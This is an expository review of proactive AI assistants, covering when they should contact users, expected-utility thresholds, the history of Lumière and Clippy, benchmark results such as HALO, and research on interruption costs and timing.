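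OpenAI's Dots do much of their research in the background, reviewing connected apps and running scheduled checks between conversations, as Southern reported in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026). OpenAI calls this proactive research and gives the Dot read-only tools for it, which can open an email or a file but can't change or send one. A wrong guess at this stage can waste the user's time with a bad suggestion, but it can't lead the Dot to make a mistaken payment.

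In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI in which an early tester's Dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. The Dot prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it. A forgotten invoice produces no event, so the Dot had to compare the work he had done with the invoices he had sent. Dots can also respond to events. According to the same account, Dots inside OpenAI start investigating as soon as somebody reports a bug in Slack.

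Duet's daytime monitoring could rely on events, periodic checks or both. The method matters to users because an assistant that only checks every few hours can reliably find an unpaid bill before evening, but may miss a meeting that is moved at ten minutes' notice.

### Continuous audio and video

The other triggers depend on records such as emails and calendar entries. An assistant that receives continuous input can respond to what a person is doing, including mistakes that leave no record.

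Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, studied unrequested help with people exploring a public dashboard of data on fatal police use of force in the United States. In their first study, a researcher secretly played the assistant, watching each participant's shared screen, listening to them think aloud, and sending help by chat without being asked. When one participant read a figure of 35% as 70%, the researcher corrected it, which an assistant that only checked a mailbox could not have done.

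Even with a person making the decisions, only 38 of 70 unrequested interventions with 14 participants got a positive response. The other 32 often failed because they came at a bad moment or the participant didn't want them, rather than because they offered the wrong kind of help.

The researchers then built SpotMe, a browser extension that uses the screen, the user's speech, and actions such as clicks to decide whether to stay silent, ask if the user wants help, or help directly. One group of settings controls the context by limiting what SpotMe may perceive, and another controls the contact decision by limiting how far it may participate. A user can therefore let it follow everything but forbid it to speak, or restrict what it sees and let it speak freely about that.

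In a study with 16 people, some kept every input on but limited SpotMe to asking or staying silent. SpotMe also showed participants some of the times it had considered helping but held back, along with its reasons. This partly solves the problem of checking an assistant's silence, because participants could see what it had held back and disagree. But some people started to click, highlight or speak differently so that SpotMe could follow them, which is extra work for the person the assistant is supposed to help. All the participants were thinking aloud in staged sessions, so it is hard to say whether people would behave this way at home.

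Continuous input takes a lot of computation because the model has to keep processing it. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) for November 19 describe a standby setting for live voice sessions, which pauses the model when nothing is happening and resumes it when someone speaks. Any speech can end standby, not just a wake word, so the setting is likely to save a lot of computation in an empty office but little in a busy kitchen.

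### Why a planned message must be revisable

An assistant often decides to send a message some time before sending it. Suppose it sees at 9:00 that the user hasn't answered their landlord and plans a reminder for 17:00. The user replies at noon. If a timer just sends the stored text at 17:00, the assistant reminds the user to do something they did five hours earlier.

In an example from *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026), a user mentions a job interview the next day, and the assistant plans to wish them luck in the morning. The user then says the interview has been called off. An assistant that doesn't reconsider its plan will still send the message, which is worse than sending nothing.

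Yang's solution is a queue of two kinds of item, which the assistant can change until delivery. A "Send" item contains text that the assistant has already written, and suits a message due in a few seconds or minutes. A "Reconsider" item contains only a time for the assistant to look at the situation again and decide whether to write anything. It suits the landlord reminder, because a lot can change in eight hours.

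Both kinds need a fresh decision when their time comes. In Yang's words, "reaching a scheduled time does not itself authorize delivery." The rule is simple to state formally. Let *D* be the set of items now due, *A* the items the assistant approves, and *R* the items it cancels, rewrites or postpones. The program accepts the assistant's plan only if:

- *A* ⊆ *D*, so the assistant approves only items that are due;
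- *A* ∩ *R* = ∅, so it doesn't approve and change the same item;
- *D* ⊆ *A* ∪ *R*, so it doesn't leave any due item undecided.

If the user's reply and the reminder arrive together, the assistant must handle both at once. If the user writes while the model is still working, the program discards the model's plan and starts again with the new message included. The program enforces these rules in ordinary code, so they don't depend on the model's memory.

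An assistant that runs periodic checks already avoids some stale messages, because it writes each one from current information. Yang objects that such an assistant usually plans only its next check. An assistant following up on an interview, a landlord and a flight needs to be able to cancel one plan without affecting the others.

Yang's design also includes an optional limit on silence, after which the assistant has to send a message if the user's permissions and quiet hours allow it. The limit keeps a conversation from dying out, which may suit a companion or a tutor. It is harder to defend for an assistant that handles everyday errands, because it would make the assistant send messages without a reason.

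Yang demonstrates the system with a sample conversation, which shows that the method can work but not how many stale messages it would prevent. The method also can't account for what the assistant doesn't know. If the user phoned the landlord instead of writing, the mailbox looks the same at 17:00 as it did at 9:00, and the assistant still sends the reminder.

### A delayed flight

Suppose a user has a 17:30 flight and plans to leave home at 15:00. At 14:10 the airline delays the flight to 19:30 and sends an email. An assistant has 50 minutes to tell the user about the delay before they leave, which could save them a long wait at the airport.

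On a fixed schedule, the assistant runs at 7:00 and sends a brief saying that the flight leaves at 17:30 and the user should set off at 15:00, which is correct at the time. It doesn't run again until the next morning, so it sends nothing about the delay, and the user goes to the airport as advised. A one-off run at 14:45 would have caught the change, but someone would have had to think to schedule it.

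An event trigger works best here. The airline's email starts a run at 14:10, and a minute or so later the user reads: "Your 17:30 flight is now due to leave at 19:30. You may not need to set off at 15:00." This works only if the airline sends the email promptly and the user's filter lets it through. If the airline posts the delay only in its own app, no email arrives to start a run, so the assistant sends nothing.

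A check every 30 minutes, on the hour and half hour, finds the email at 14:30 and sends much the same message, with half an hour to spare. An hourly check on the hour finds it at 15:00, as the user is leaving. An hourly check at five past finds nothing at 14:05 and doesn't find the email until 15:05, when the user is already on the road.

If the checks are *T* minutes apart and could fall at any point relative to the delay, the chance of a check within the 50 minutes is 50/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. That chance is 100% with half-hourly checks, 83% with hourly checks, and 28% with checks every three hours.

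With continuous audio or video, the assistant monitors the user rather than the airline, so it detects nothing new at 14:10. At 14:50 it might hear the user say "I need to go in ten minutes", look up the flight and reply, "Before you go, your flight is now due to leave at 19:30." If the user packs in silence, an assistant with only a microphone has nothing to respond to. One that can see the screen would notice the delay if the user opened the email, but by then the user would know about it too.

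Whichever trigger finds the delay, the assistant must also cancel or move any reminder it planned earlier. If the morning run queued a "time to leave" reminder for 14:55 and it stays there, the user will get two contradictory messages within the hour. The airline may also revise the delay. If it announces at 14:40 that the flight will now leave at 18:00, the user should set off at 15:30. An assistant that remembers its first message can write, "The delay is now only 30 minutes, so ignore what I said about 19:30." Without that memory, it might report the half-hour delay as new and leave the user to work out which message to believe.

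## Deciding whether contact is worth making

When an airline delays a flight by two hours, an assistant can be almost certain that the traveler wants to know. Most of what it finds is less clear. If a plumber's invoice is due tomorrow, the user might have forgotten it, plan to pay it tonight, or be withholding payment until the plumber comes back and fixes the leak. The mailbox may look the same in all three cases, and the assistant still has to choose whether to stay silent, tell the user, ask them, or act.

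Researchers often analyze whether an assistant should contact a user with a method that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The method compares making contact with staying silent, based on how likely the user is to want help and how much each kind of mistake would harm them.

### The expected-utility rule

Horvitz considers a program that estimates how likely the user is to have a particular goal, then either acts to support that goal or does nothing. The user either has the goal or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a number, called its utility, that measures how good it would be for the user. The expected utility of a choice is the average utility of its two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is.

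Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the user wants help. Then:

- expected utility of acting = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)
- expected utility of silence = *p* × *u*(silence, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(silence, unwanted)

The program should choose whichever is higher. To find the break-even point, let *B* be how much better acting is than silence when the user wants help, and *C* how much worse it is when they don't. The two choices are equally good when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives a threshold of

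*t* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The program should act only if *p*, the probability that the user wants the action, is above the threshold *t*. If a wanted action is worth 10, an unwanted one is worth −10, and silence is worth 0 either way, the threshold is 10/20, or 0.5. If an unwanted action is worth −40, the threshold rises to 40/50, or 0.8.

Only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters, so nobody has to decide what one unit of utility means. The formula can also be used to find the ratio that a confidence threshold implies. Someone who wants an assistant to act only when it is 90% sure is treating a mistake as nine times as bad as a success is good.

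### Asking as a third option

Horvitz then adds the option of asking the user first. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action. But when the user does want help, a question is worth slightly less than simply getting the job done, because they have to answer it. These are invented utilities for the plumber's invoice, where acting means paying it:

| Choice | Help wanted | Help unwanted | Expected utility |
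|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 20*p* − 10 |
| Ask | 7 | −2 | 9*p* − 2 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than staying silent when 9*p* − 2 is above 0, which means *p* is above 2/9, or about 0.22. Paying the bill is better than asking when 20*p* − 10 is above 9*p* − 2, which means *p* is above 8/11, or about 0.73. The assistant should therefore stay silent when *p* is below 0.22, ask when it is between 0.22 and 0.73, and pay when it is above 0.73. If the assistant couldn't ask, it would pay whenever *p* was above 0.5.

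Changing one utility at a time moves these bands:

| Change | Stay silent below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.22 and 0.73 | 0.73 |
| An unwanted question costs 5, not 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 and 0.63 | 0.63 |
| An unwanted action costs 40, not 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 and 0.93 | 0.93 |
| An unwanted action costs 3, not 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Missing a real need costs 5, not 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 and 0.73 | 0.73 |

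An assistant has almost no reason to ask the user before taking an action that is easy to undo, such as putting a provisional entry in a calendar, but it has strong reason to ask before making a payment that is hard to reverse.

The second row has an awkward consequence. If questions become more annoying, perhaps because the user is busy, the assistant should stay silent more often, but it should also act without asking more often. At a cost of 7, it should never ask at all. This follows only if the cost of an unwanted action stays the same, though. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. (How researchers measure the cost of an interruption is a separate matter.)

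The method works with any number of options. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on assistants that start interactions, plots each option's expected utility as a straight line against *p*. The best option at any value of *p* is the one with the highest line. Suppose that telling the user about the invoice is worth 5 if they want help and −1 if they don't. Telling is then the best option when *p* is between 0.17 and 0.33, and asking is best between 0.33 and 0.73.

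### LookOut and the source of the numbers

Horvitz's LookOut program applied this method to Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or arrange a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to correct. If it couldn't identify a day and time, it showed a whole week instead of guessing. If the user ignored a question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

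Users could change LookOut's default utilities or set its two thresholds directly. Setting the thresholds is probably easier, because few people could assign a number to how much an unwanted question bothers them, but most can tell when a program asks too many.

The probability is harder to get right. It needs to be calibrated, meaning that when the program estimates 80%, the user wants help about 80% of the time. Horvitz's team first trained LookOut on about 1,000 emails, half of which were relevant to the calendar. In a real inbox, perhaps one message in twenty is. If a classifier trained on an even mix gives an email a probability of 0.8, the figure corrected for the real mix is only about 0.17. With the utilities above, the uncorrected figure would lead the program to act when it should stay silent.

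LookOut kept learning by observing which emails led the user to open the calendar, and this would probably have reduced such errors over time. Horvitz presents it as a demonstration and reports no trial of whether it made its users better off.

Language-model assistants often skip the calculation, and the model directly outputs a decision on whether to contact the user. A developer could instead have the model estimate the probability that the user wants to be contacted, and have ordinary code apply the threshold. This would make it easy to adjust how readily the assistant contacts users, but the developer would first have to check the model's estimates against what users wanted.

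### Waiting, permission and repeated contact

In its simplest form, the rule compares contact now with no contact at all, but an assistant that stays silent at noon can still write at six. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the user needs help with the plumber's invoice. Asking now has an expected utility of 9 × 0.4 − 2 = 1.6, so it is better than never asking. But if the assistant will know by evening whether the user has dealt with the bill, it should wait and ask only if they haven't, which has an expected utility of 0.4 × (9 − 2) = 2.8. If the message were about a flight leaving in an hour, waiting would destroy most of its value.

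Tang and colleagues therefore count the chance to contact the user later as part of the value of silence. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which waiting also lets the assistant use spare computing power. At 9 p.m. an assistant notices that a researcher's project lacks some supporting experiments. The researcher is busy running the main experiments, so the assistant leaves the supporting ones until the researcher is asleep and the processors are free.

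Tang and colleagues also treat permission as a requirement that benefits can't outweigh. Under the simple rule, a large enough benefit could justify paying a bill without permission. In their version, the assistant first removes every option the user hasn't authorized and then compares the rest, though it can still ask for permission. They similarly rule out actions that are too likely to cause severe harm.

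Asking a question gives an assistant useful information only if some answer would change what it does. If the assistant would send the same reminder whatever the user replied, it should send the reminder without asking.

The simple rule also treats each contact separately, but the tenth unwanted message of the day is likely to do more harm than the first. By then the user may have stopped reading the messages, which would make even a useful eleventh one less valuable. Accounting for these effects requires modeling how each contact changes the user's reactions to later ones, which is much harder than setting a threshold.

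### Rare needs and false alarms

An assistant that rarely makes a mistake can still send mostly unwanted messages, because most checks find nothing the user needs to know. Suppose it runs 48 checks a day, and 3 of them coincide with a real need. If it detects 90% of real needs (its sensitivity) and stays silent at 90% of the other checks (its specificity), it will send an average of 2.7 useful messages and 4.5 unwanted ones a day.

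- Useful contacts: 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 a day
- False alarms: 45 × 0.1 = 4.5 a day

The user gets about seven messages a day, and 37.5% of them are useful. Detecting every real need would raise that share only to 40%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, because the assistant has 15 times as many chances to raise a false alarm as to detect a real need.

When the assistant detects something, the probability of a real need is 0.375, not 0.9, so with the utilities above, it should ask. To justify acting without asking, it would need a specificity of almost 98%.

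On a day with only one real need, the same assistant produces 0.9 useful contacts and 4.7 false alarms. The probability that a detection is real drops to 0.16, which is below the threshold for asking, so the assistant should say nothing, even though it is no less accurate than before. An assistant that always applies the same standard for what looks important will therefore bother people most in the weeks when they need it least.

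The calculation treats every check as independent. In practice, an assistant that misreads a newsletter at 9:00 will probably misread it again at 9:30.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft's Office Assistant, which featured Clippy, grew partly out of Lumière, a research project Microsoft began in 1993. Lumière was far more cautious about interrupting users than the Office Assistant was.

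*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that watched for signs that someone was having trouble, such as searching through several menus, undoing what they had just done, or stopping suddenly after a burst of activity. Lumière combined these signs in a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how each piece of evidence changes the probability of different explanations. A pause, for example, could mean that the user was stuck or that the phone had rung.

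The Lumière prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. It estimated which one the user had and, separately, how likely they were to want help at that moment. If the second probability exceeded a threshold, a small window offered advice. A slider in the window let the user set the threshold higher or lower to be interrupted less or more often. If the user ignored the window, it closed by itself with a short apology, and Lumière didn't offer help again until its best guess about the problem changed.

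Microsoft used only part of this in Office 97. The Office Assistant could recognize thousands of goals, but it considered only the user's most recent actions and kept no record of their skill. More importantly, it used the Bayesian model only when the user asked for help. According to Horvitz's own history, *Lumiere Project*, a fairly simple set of rules decided when the character would appear with a tip, and the researchers worried about this plan because they expected the tips to be distracting.

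Clippy's most notorious rule was to offer help with a letter when someone typed "Dear" and a name at the start of a document. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, calls this "really *the* mistake" in the Clippy chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*. Anyone who accepted the offer got a complicated set of letter-writing options, most of which went unused.

The rule probably identified the user's goal correctly nearly every time. But Lumière's designers distinguished a goal, which is what the user is trying to do, from a need, which is something that would make it easier. A person who types "Dear Grandma" is almost certainly writing a letter but almost certainly doesn't need help. The decision to make contact should depend on the probability that the user has a need.

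The assistant also didn't learn from refusals. Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor whose research had influenced its design, complains in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that it kept offering to help with letters no matter how many times the user refused. Each refusal was evidence that the user didn't want this help, so a program that updated its probabilities would soon have stopped offering.

Microsoft turned the Office Assistant off by default in 2001 and removed it in Office 2007. The people involved still disagree about why it failed. Sinofsky says that a Microsoft researcher blamed the Office team for using too little of the Bayesian technology. Sinofsky thinks the technology wasn't good enough for a product with so many commands. Both explanations could be true, and the Office Assistant's failure isn't enough to resolve the disagreement, because Microsoft never shipped Lumière's method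 for deciding when to interrupt.

The character itself may also have contributed. Swartz, in *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, found that an assistant's appearance, manners and even label could all affect how people responded to it. By contrast, the spelling checker's red line draws attention to a possible error without stopping anyone from typing, as SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy* points out. The line is often wrong, especially about names, but ignoring it takes almost no effort, so *C* is small and a low threshold makes sense.

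Clippy's reputation is weak evidence that people dislike unrequested help in general. Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, in *Be Quiet?*, had 49 students edit a document in an unfamiliar program. One group used a paper manual, another could ask an animated assistant questions, and a third had an assistant that also made suggestions. A researcher in another room secretly chose what the assistant said. The researcher suggested each command at most once, and only if the student hadn't already used it or asked about it.

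Of the 15 students who received suggestions, 12 reacted favorably. In the group whose assistant only answered questions, 4 of 18 liked the idea of adding suggestions. Everyone who used an assistant knew Clippy, and their impressions of it were very negative. When people predict whether they would want unrequested help, they may therefore be judging partly by the bad help they remember. The experiment shows that people can welcome good suggestions, but it used a human expert and a simple task, so it doesn't show that software could reliably produce them.

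### How well language models decide

In 2024, Lu and colleagues released ProactiveBench, an early test in which language models received a record of someone's activity and had to propose a useful task or none at all. They scored the results with a second model, trained on people's decisions to accept or reject such proposals. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lu and colleagues' assistant reached an F1 score of 66.47%. F1 combines precision, the share of proposals that were right, with recall, the share of real needs that the assistant found.

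Later benchmarks made the task more realistic. Pei and colleagues describe PROBE (2025), in which an assistant has to search documents for a problem that is holding someone up, and ProAgentBench (2026), which uses real computer activity. *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether models could follow a chat and keep a timetable up to date without being asked. The best method for single steps had 58.2% recall and 53.9% precision, so nearly half of its changes were wrong. The highest success rate for whole timetables was 27.2%.

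Nearly all the models tested in ProEvent wrongly intervened more often than they missed a need. Deletions were a particular problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was right only 38.4% of the time when it deleted an event. A wrong deletion is much worse than an unnecessary reminder because the user may not notice for days that an appointment has disappeared.

HALO, published in October 2026, examines the whole decision about whether to make contact in more detail. It uses 400 scenarios about 50 fictional people, on subjects such as travel, health and money. At a given point in a scenario, the model receives the events so far and can search emails, a calendar, databases and files. It then stays silent, draws attention to something, prepares something such as a draft, or takes an action with outside effects, such as a payment. Twenty trained annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, with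 one verdict for each response. They counted silence as acceptable when nothing was worth doing yet.

| Model | Stayed silent | Too early | Did too much | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.6% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
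| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 30.4% |

Even the best model gave an unacceptable response more than a quarter of the time. Of all the rejected responses, 61.2% came too early or went too far. Early contact was almost three times as common as late contact.

The two leading models stayed silent far more often than most of the others. At the same 623 moments in the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gained 6 points by intervening acceptably more often, but lost 21 points by intervening when silence would have been acceptable.

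However, staying silent often isn't enough, because a good model has to pick the right occasions. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, also stayed silent fairly often, but the annotators thought it should have helped in nearly half of those cases, compared with about a quarter for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A larger Qwen model intervened much more often than the small one and scored better.

Models seem to write better reminders when they look things up first. The annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders from models that had read something in the person's databases or files, compared with 40.8% of the rest. The gap shrank to about 9 percentage points when the researchers compared reminders at the same point in the same scenario, and even that doesn't prove that reading caused the improvement. One household scenario shows why it might have. A good reminder included an instruction not to pry at a panel and explained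 how to get someone sent out, while a worse one recommended freeing the panel and gave no usable contact.

HALO's scores are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how many messages a user would welcome. Every scenario contains a need, whereas an ordinary mailbox can go for hours without one, and the proportion of false alarms rises when needs are rare. The annotators also had similar backgrounds and judged on behalf of fictional people. The test doesn't measure how users respond or how irritation builds up over repeated contacts.

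### Training an assistant on preferences

A single threshold can't suit everybody, so another approach is to train the assistant on what different people prefer. But a new user has no history, and early mistakes may lead them to switch the assistant off.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this with simulated users. Language models played 1,000 people with different backgrounds, each going through a week of daily activities and reacting to an assistant. The researchers sorted the reactions into five kinds of preference: when to make contact, which subjects matter, how much the assistant may do alone, how it should phrase things, and how it should adapt to different settings. They then trained an assistant on the results.

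Once a real person starts using it, the assistant adapts to simple feedback by adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs. This requires no retraining, so the feedback can stay on the user's device. In simulations, the trained assistant made better timing decisions than an untrained one. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalized assistant's responses, and their reported satisfaction, trust and comfort rose over several sessions.

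This is promising for the first days of use, when the assistant would otherwise know nothing. But the 34 participants responded to scenarios in the style of a phone app, so nobody missed a real deadline or had a real dinner interrupted. The simulated people may also be more consistent or patient than real ones. The study also measured what people liked, which is only part of whether the assistant helped them.

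### Why accepting a suggestion is weak evidence of benefit

Companies can easily count how often users accept a suggestion, and developers can train a model to increase that number. Several old experiments show why the number can mislead.

Before building Lumière, Horvitz and colleagues had experts in another room watch people using Excel and send them typed advice. The users thought the advice came from an experimental program. When the advice was wrong, they often took it seriously anyway and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed the user's goal correctly, and gave more advice of the same kind. An assistant that learns from whether users accept its advice could make the same mistake.

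People can also like help that makes no measurable difference. The students who received suggestions in *Be Quiet?* took an average of 874 seconds to finish editing, compared with 869 for those whose assistant only answered questions and 805 for those with a manual. Neither these differences nor those in how many commands the students remembered were statistically significant. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the students' enthusiasm wasn't evidence of one.

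Nass's redesign of Clippy for Microsoft was an even clearer example. After giving advice, the new version asked whether it had helped. If the user said no, it pretended to be angry and opened an email complaining to Microsoft about its help system. According to Nass, all 25 people who saw it loved it, although the advice was no better than before.

Acceptance also covers only the messages an assistant sends. When it stays silent, it gets no feedback on whether the user needed help, a problem Tang and colleagues call selective feedback. Suppose a user has three real needs in a day. One assistant sends a single message, about the most obvious need, and the user accepts it. Another sends four messages and the user accepts three. The first has an acceptance rate of 100% and the second 75%, but the second dealt with all three needs. By the earlier utilities for asking, the first assistant was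 worth 7 and the second 19.

Even an accurate suggestion may change nothing. Suppose 90 out of 100 people who get a reminder about a bill accept it and pay on time. If 82 out of 100 similar people would have paid on time without one, the reminder made a difference to only about 8 of the 90. The other 82 accepted a reminder they didn't need.

People can also benefit from messages they dismiss. Someone who reads that their flight's gate has changed and then dismisses the message may have benefited a great deal, but an acceptance count would record the message as a failure.

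To measure the benefit of contact, a company would have to compare outcomes with and without it. It could randomly withhold a small share of low-stakes messages and compare late fees, missed appointments or time spent on chores. It should also measure drawbacks, such as time lost to interruptions and the number of people who turn the assistant off. Tang and colleagues say that such experiments are appropriate only when they are ethical and safe. A company should not withhold a warning about a flight, for example, because the passenger could miss it.

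Questionnaires could add what people thought of the experience, but Zargham and colleagues note that researchers have validated two common ones, the System Usability Scale and the User Experience Questionnaire, only on reactive systems. Neither covers whether a message came at a good time or whether the user had agreed to what the assistant did. A proactive assistant could therefore get a high usability score from people who didn't want it to contact them.

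## Choosing the moment: the cost of interruption

A message worth sending can still arrive at a bad time. A reminder about the plumber's invoice is equally useful at 11:00, when the user is halfway through a difficult calculation, and at 12:30, when they are waiting for a sandwich, but it does more harm at 11:00. The interruption cost is whatever a person loses because a message interrupted what they were doing. The expected-utility rule includes the harm of unwanted messages, but wanted messages also have an interruption cost, which an assistant can often reduce by waiting.

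### Lost time, errors and stress

An interrupted person spends time on the message and more time getting back into their work. They may also make mistakes when they resume, feel more stress, or become annoyed enough to switch the assistant off.

*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) measured the lost time by logging the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. The employees received about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour. If someone switched to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert, the researchers assumed the alert had caused the switch.

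| | Email | Instant message |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that people responded to within 15 seconds | 41% | 71% |
| Average time before returning to any earlier program | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
| Further time before fully resuming work, after an immediate response | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |

The times varied widely. After 27% of alerts, people took more than two hours to return to the window they had just been using. They returned sooner when they could still see most of that window, perhaps because it reminded them of the unfinished work.

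Reading one message can't account for figures this high. Once people had opened their email, they also went through other messages and programs, and some of that was presumably useful. When they switched several minutes after an alert, probably by their own choice, they took about as long to resume work as when they switched immediately. The alert seems to affect when people leave their work more than how long they stay away.

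Turning off alerts doesn't reduce interruptions for everyone. In a later field study, *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found that some people concentrated better without email notifications, while others interrupted themselves more often to check for new mail. A silent assistant might therefore not reduce interruptions unless its user trusts it to speak up when something matters.

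Even very short interruptions can cause errors. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), people carried out a series of steps in a fixed order. Interruptions of about three seconds doubled the rate at which they lost their place, and those of about four and a half seconds tripled it. Reading a notification can take that long.

Stress is easier to miss because it may not affect the speed or quality of the work. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had people answer a set of emails and interrupted some of them with questions. The interrupted group finished in about 20 minutes, compared with nearly 23 for the others, and the quality was no worse. But they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort, whether or not the questions concerned the same subject as the emails. The researchers concluded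 that people make up for interruptions by working faster. The experiment was too short to show what happens when someone works like this all day.

### Four ways to time an interruption

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested four ways of deciding when an interruption happens:

- Immediate: the message breaks in as soon as it is ready.
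- Negotiated: a signal shows that a message is waiting, and the person decides when to deal with it.
- Mediated: a program estimates when the person is free and delivers the message then.
- Scheduled: messages arrive at times fixed in advance.

McFarlane had 36 people play a computer game in which they caught figures jumping from a building. Occasionally, a matching task interrupted the game. When players could negotiate when to respond, they did well at the game but sometimes left the matching tasks waiting. When they had to respond immediately, they did the matching tasks promptly but made more mistakes in the game. No method was best on every measure. The results support negotiation unless even a small delay in handling the interruption would matter.

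A morning brief is a scheduled interruption, and a speaker that starts talking is an immediate one. A phone notification is mostly negotiated, because the person can choose when to respond, although the buzz is itself a small interruption. Negotiation works better when the notification hints at its content. Someone who sees "Flight delayed" can decide whether to stop working, but with "1 new message" they have to open it first.

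A proactive assistant that judges when to write uses the mediated method. The user doesn't have to manage waiting messages, but the method depends on the assistant's estimate of how busy they are. If the estimate is wrong, the user may get an urgent message late without knowing that the assistant held it back.

### Holding a message until a deadline

Bounded deferral limits this risk. The assistant holds a message until the user seems free or a deadline passes. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) studied the method in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*.

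The deadline should depend on when the user needs to act. In the earlier example of the delayed flight, the user plans to leave home at 15:00. If they are on a call until 14:30, the assistant can wait until it ends. If the call runs late, the assistant should interrupt by about 14:55, because after that the user may already be on the way to the airport.

A simple model shows how much the deadline matters. Suppose good moments come at random, once every *m* minutes on average, and the deadline is *D* minutes away. The chance that a good moment comes before the deadline is 1 − e^(−*D*/*m*), and the average wait is *m* multiplied by that chance. If good moments come every 20 minutes on average, the results are:

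| Deadline | Chance of a good moment in time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 22% | 4 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 63% | 13 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 95% | 19 minutes |

Extending the deadline from 20 minutes to an hour adds only about six minutes to the average wait but reduces the share of messages that arrive at a bad moment from 37% to 5%. A message that can wait an hour should usually have an hour's deadline. With a five-minute deadline, the assistant will interrupt at a bad moment most of the time, so it might as well send the message immediately.

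Good moments are less random than in the model. A meeting usually ends at the time shown in the calendar, so the wait is easier to predict. As with any planned message, the assistant should check that the news is still true before delivering it.

### Estimating interruptibility

To use the mediated method or bounded deferral, an assistant has to estimate interruptibility, which is how little a person would lose by being interrupted at a given moment. In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005) showed that fairly simple signals can support a useful estimate. They recorded four office workers over several weeks and asked them at intervals to rate their interruptibility on a five-point scale. They then noted things in the recordings that a sensor could detect, such as talking, typing, a phone in use or an open door.

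A statistical model using these signals was about 80% accurate at telling the moments that workers rated least interruptible from all the others. People who watched clips of the same workers were about 77% accurate. Most moments weren't in the least interruptible group, so a program that always guessed that the worker could be interrupted would have been right about 68% of the time. The model beat that baseline by about 12 percentage points, and much of that advantage came from detecting whether anyone was talking, which requires a microphone.

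Later researchers looked for breakpoints, which ADAPT Centre's *Be Proactive! The Future of Voice Assistants?* describes as moments when an interruption is less distracting, often because the person has just finished part of a task. A phone can look for breakpoints in how its owner moves and uses it, without estimating how busy they are in general. In *Attention and Engagement-Awareness in the Wild*, Okoshi, Tsubouchi and colleagues (2017) tried this with more than 680,000 users of a Japanese phone app. When the app held notifications until it detected a breakpoint, people took about half as long to respond.

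This study was much larger than the one in four offices, and it tested what happened when the app acted on its estimates. But a quick response to a notification is weak evidence that it helped anyone, as is an accepted suggestion.

### Asking people at home whether now is a good time

Smart speakers need a different kind of estimate because people move around at home and the speaker stays put. For *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?* (2020), Cha, Kim and colleagues put a homemade speaker in each of 20 shared dormitory rooms in South Korea for a week. About every 20 minutes during waking hours, it asked the two students in the room, "Is now a good time to talk?" They answered yes or no and said what they were doing. Of 3,500 usable answers, 53% were yes.

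| Activity | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Just returned from outside | 98% |
| Using the internet or a phone | 92% |
| Resting | 85% |
| Doing chores | 85% |
| Watching videos | 72% |
| Eating | 60% |
| Talking to someone in the room | 40% |
| About to go out | 37% |
| Playing a video game | 36% |
| Working or studying | 21% |
| Sleeping | 4% |

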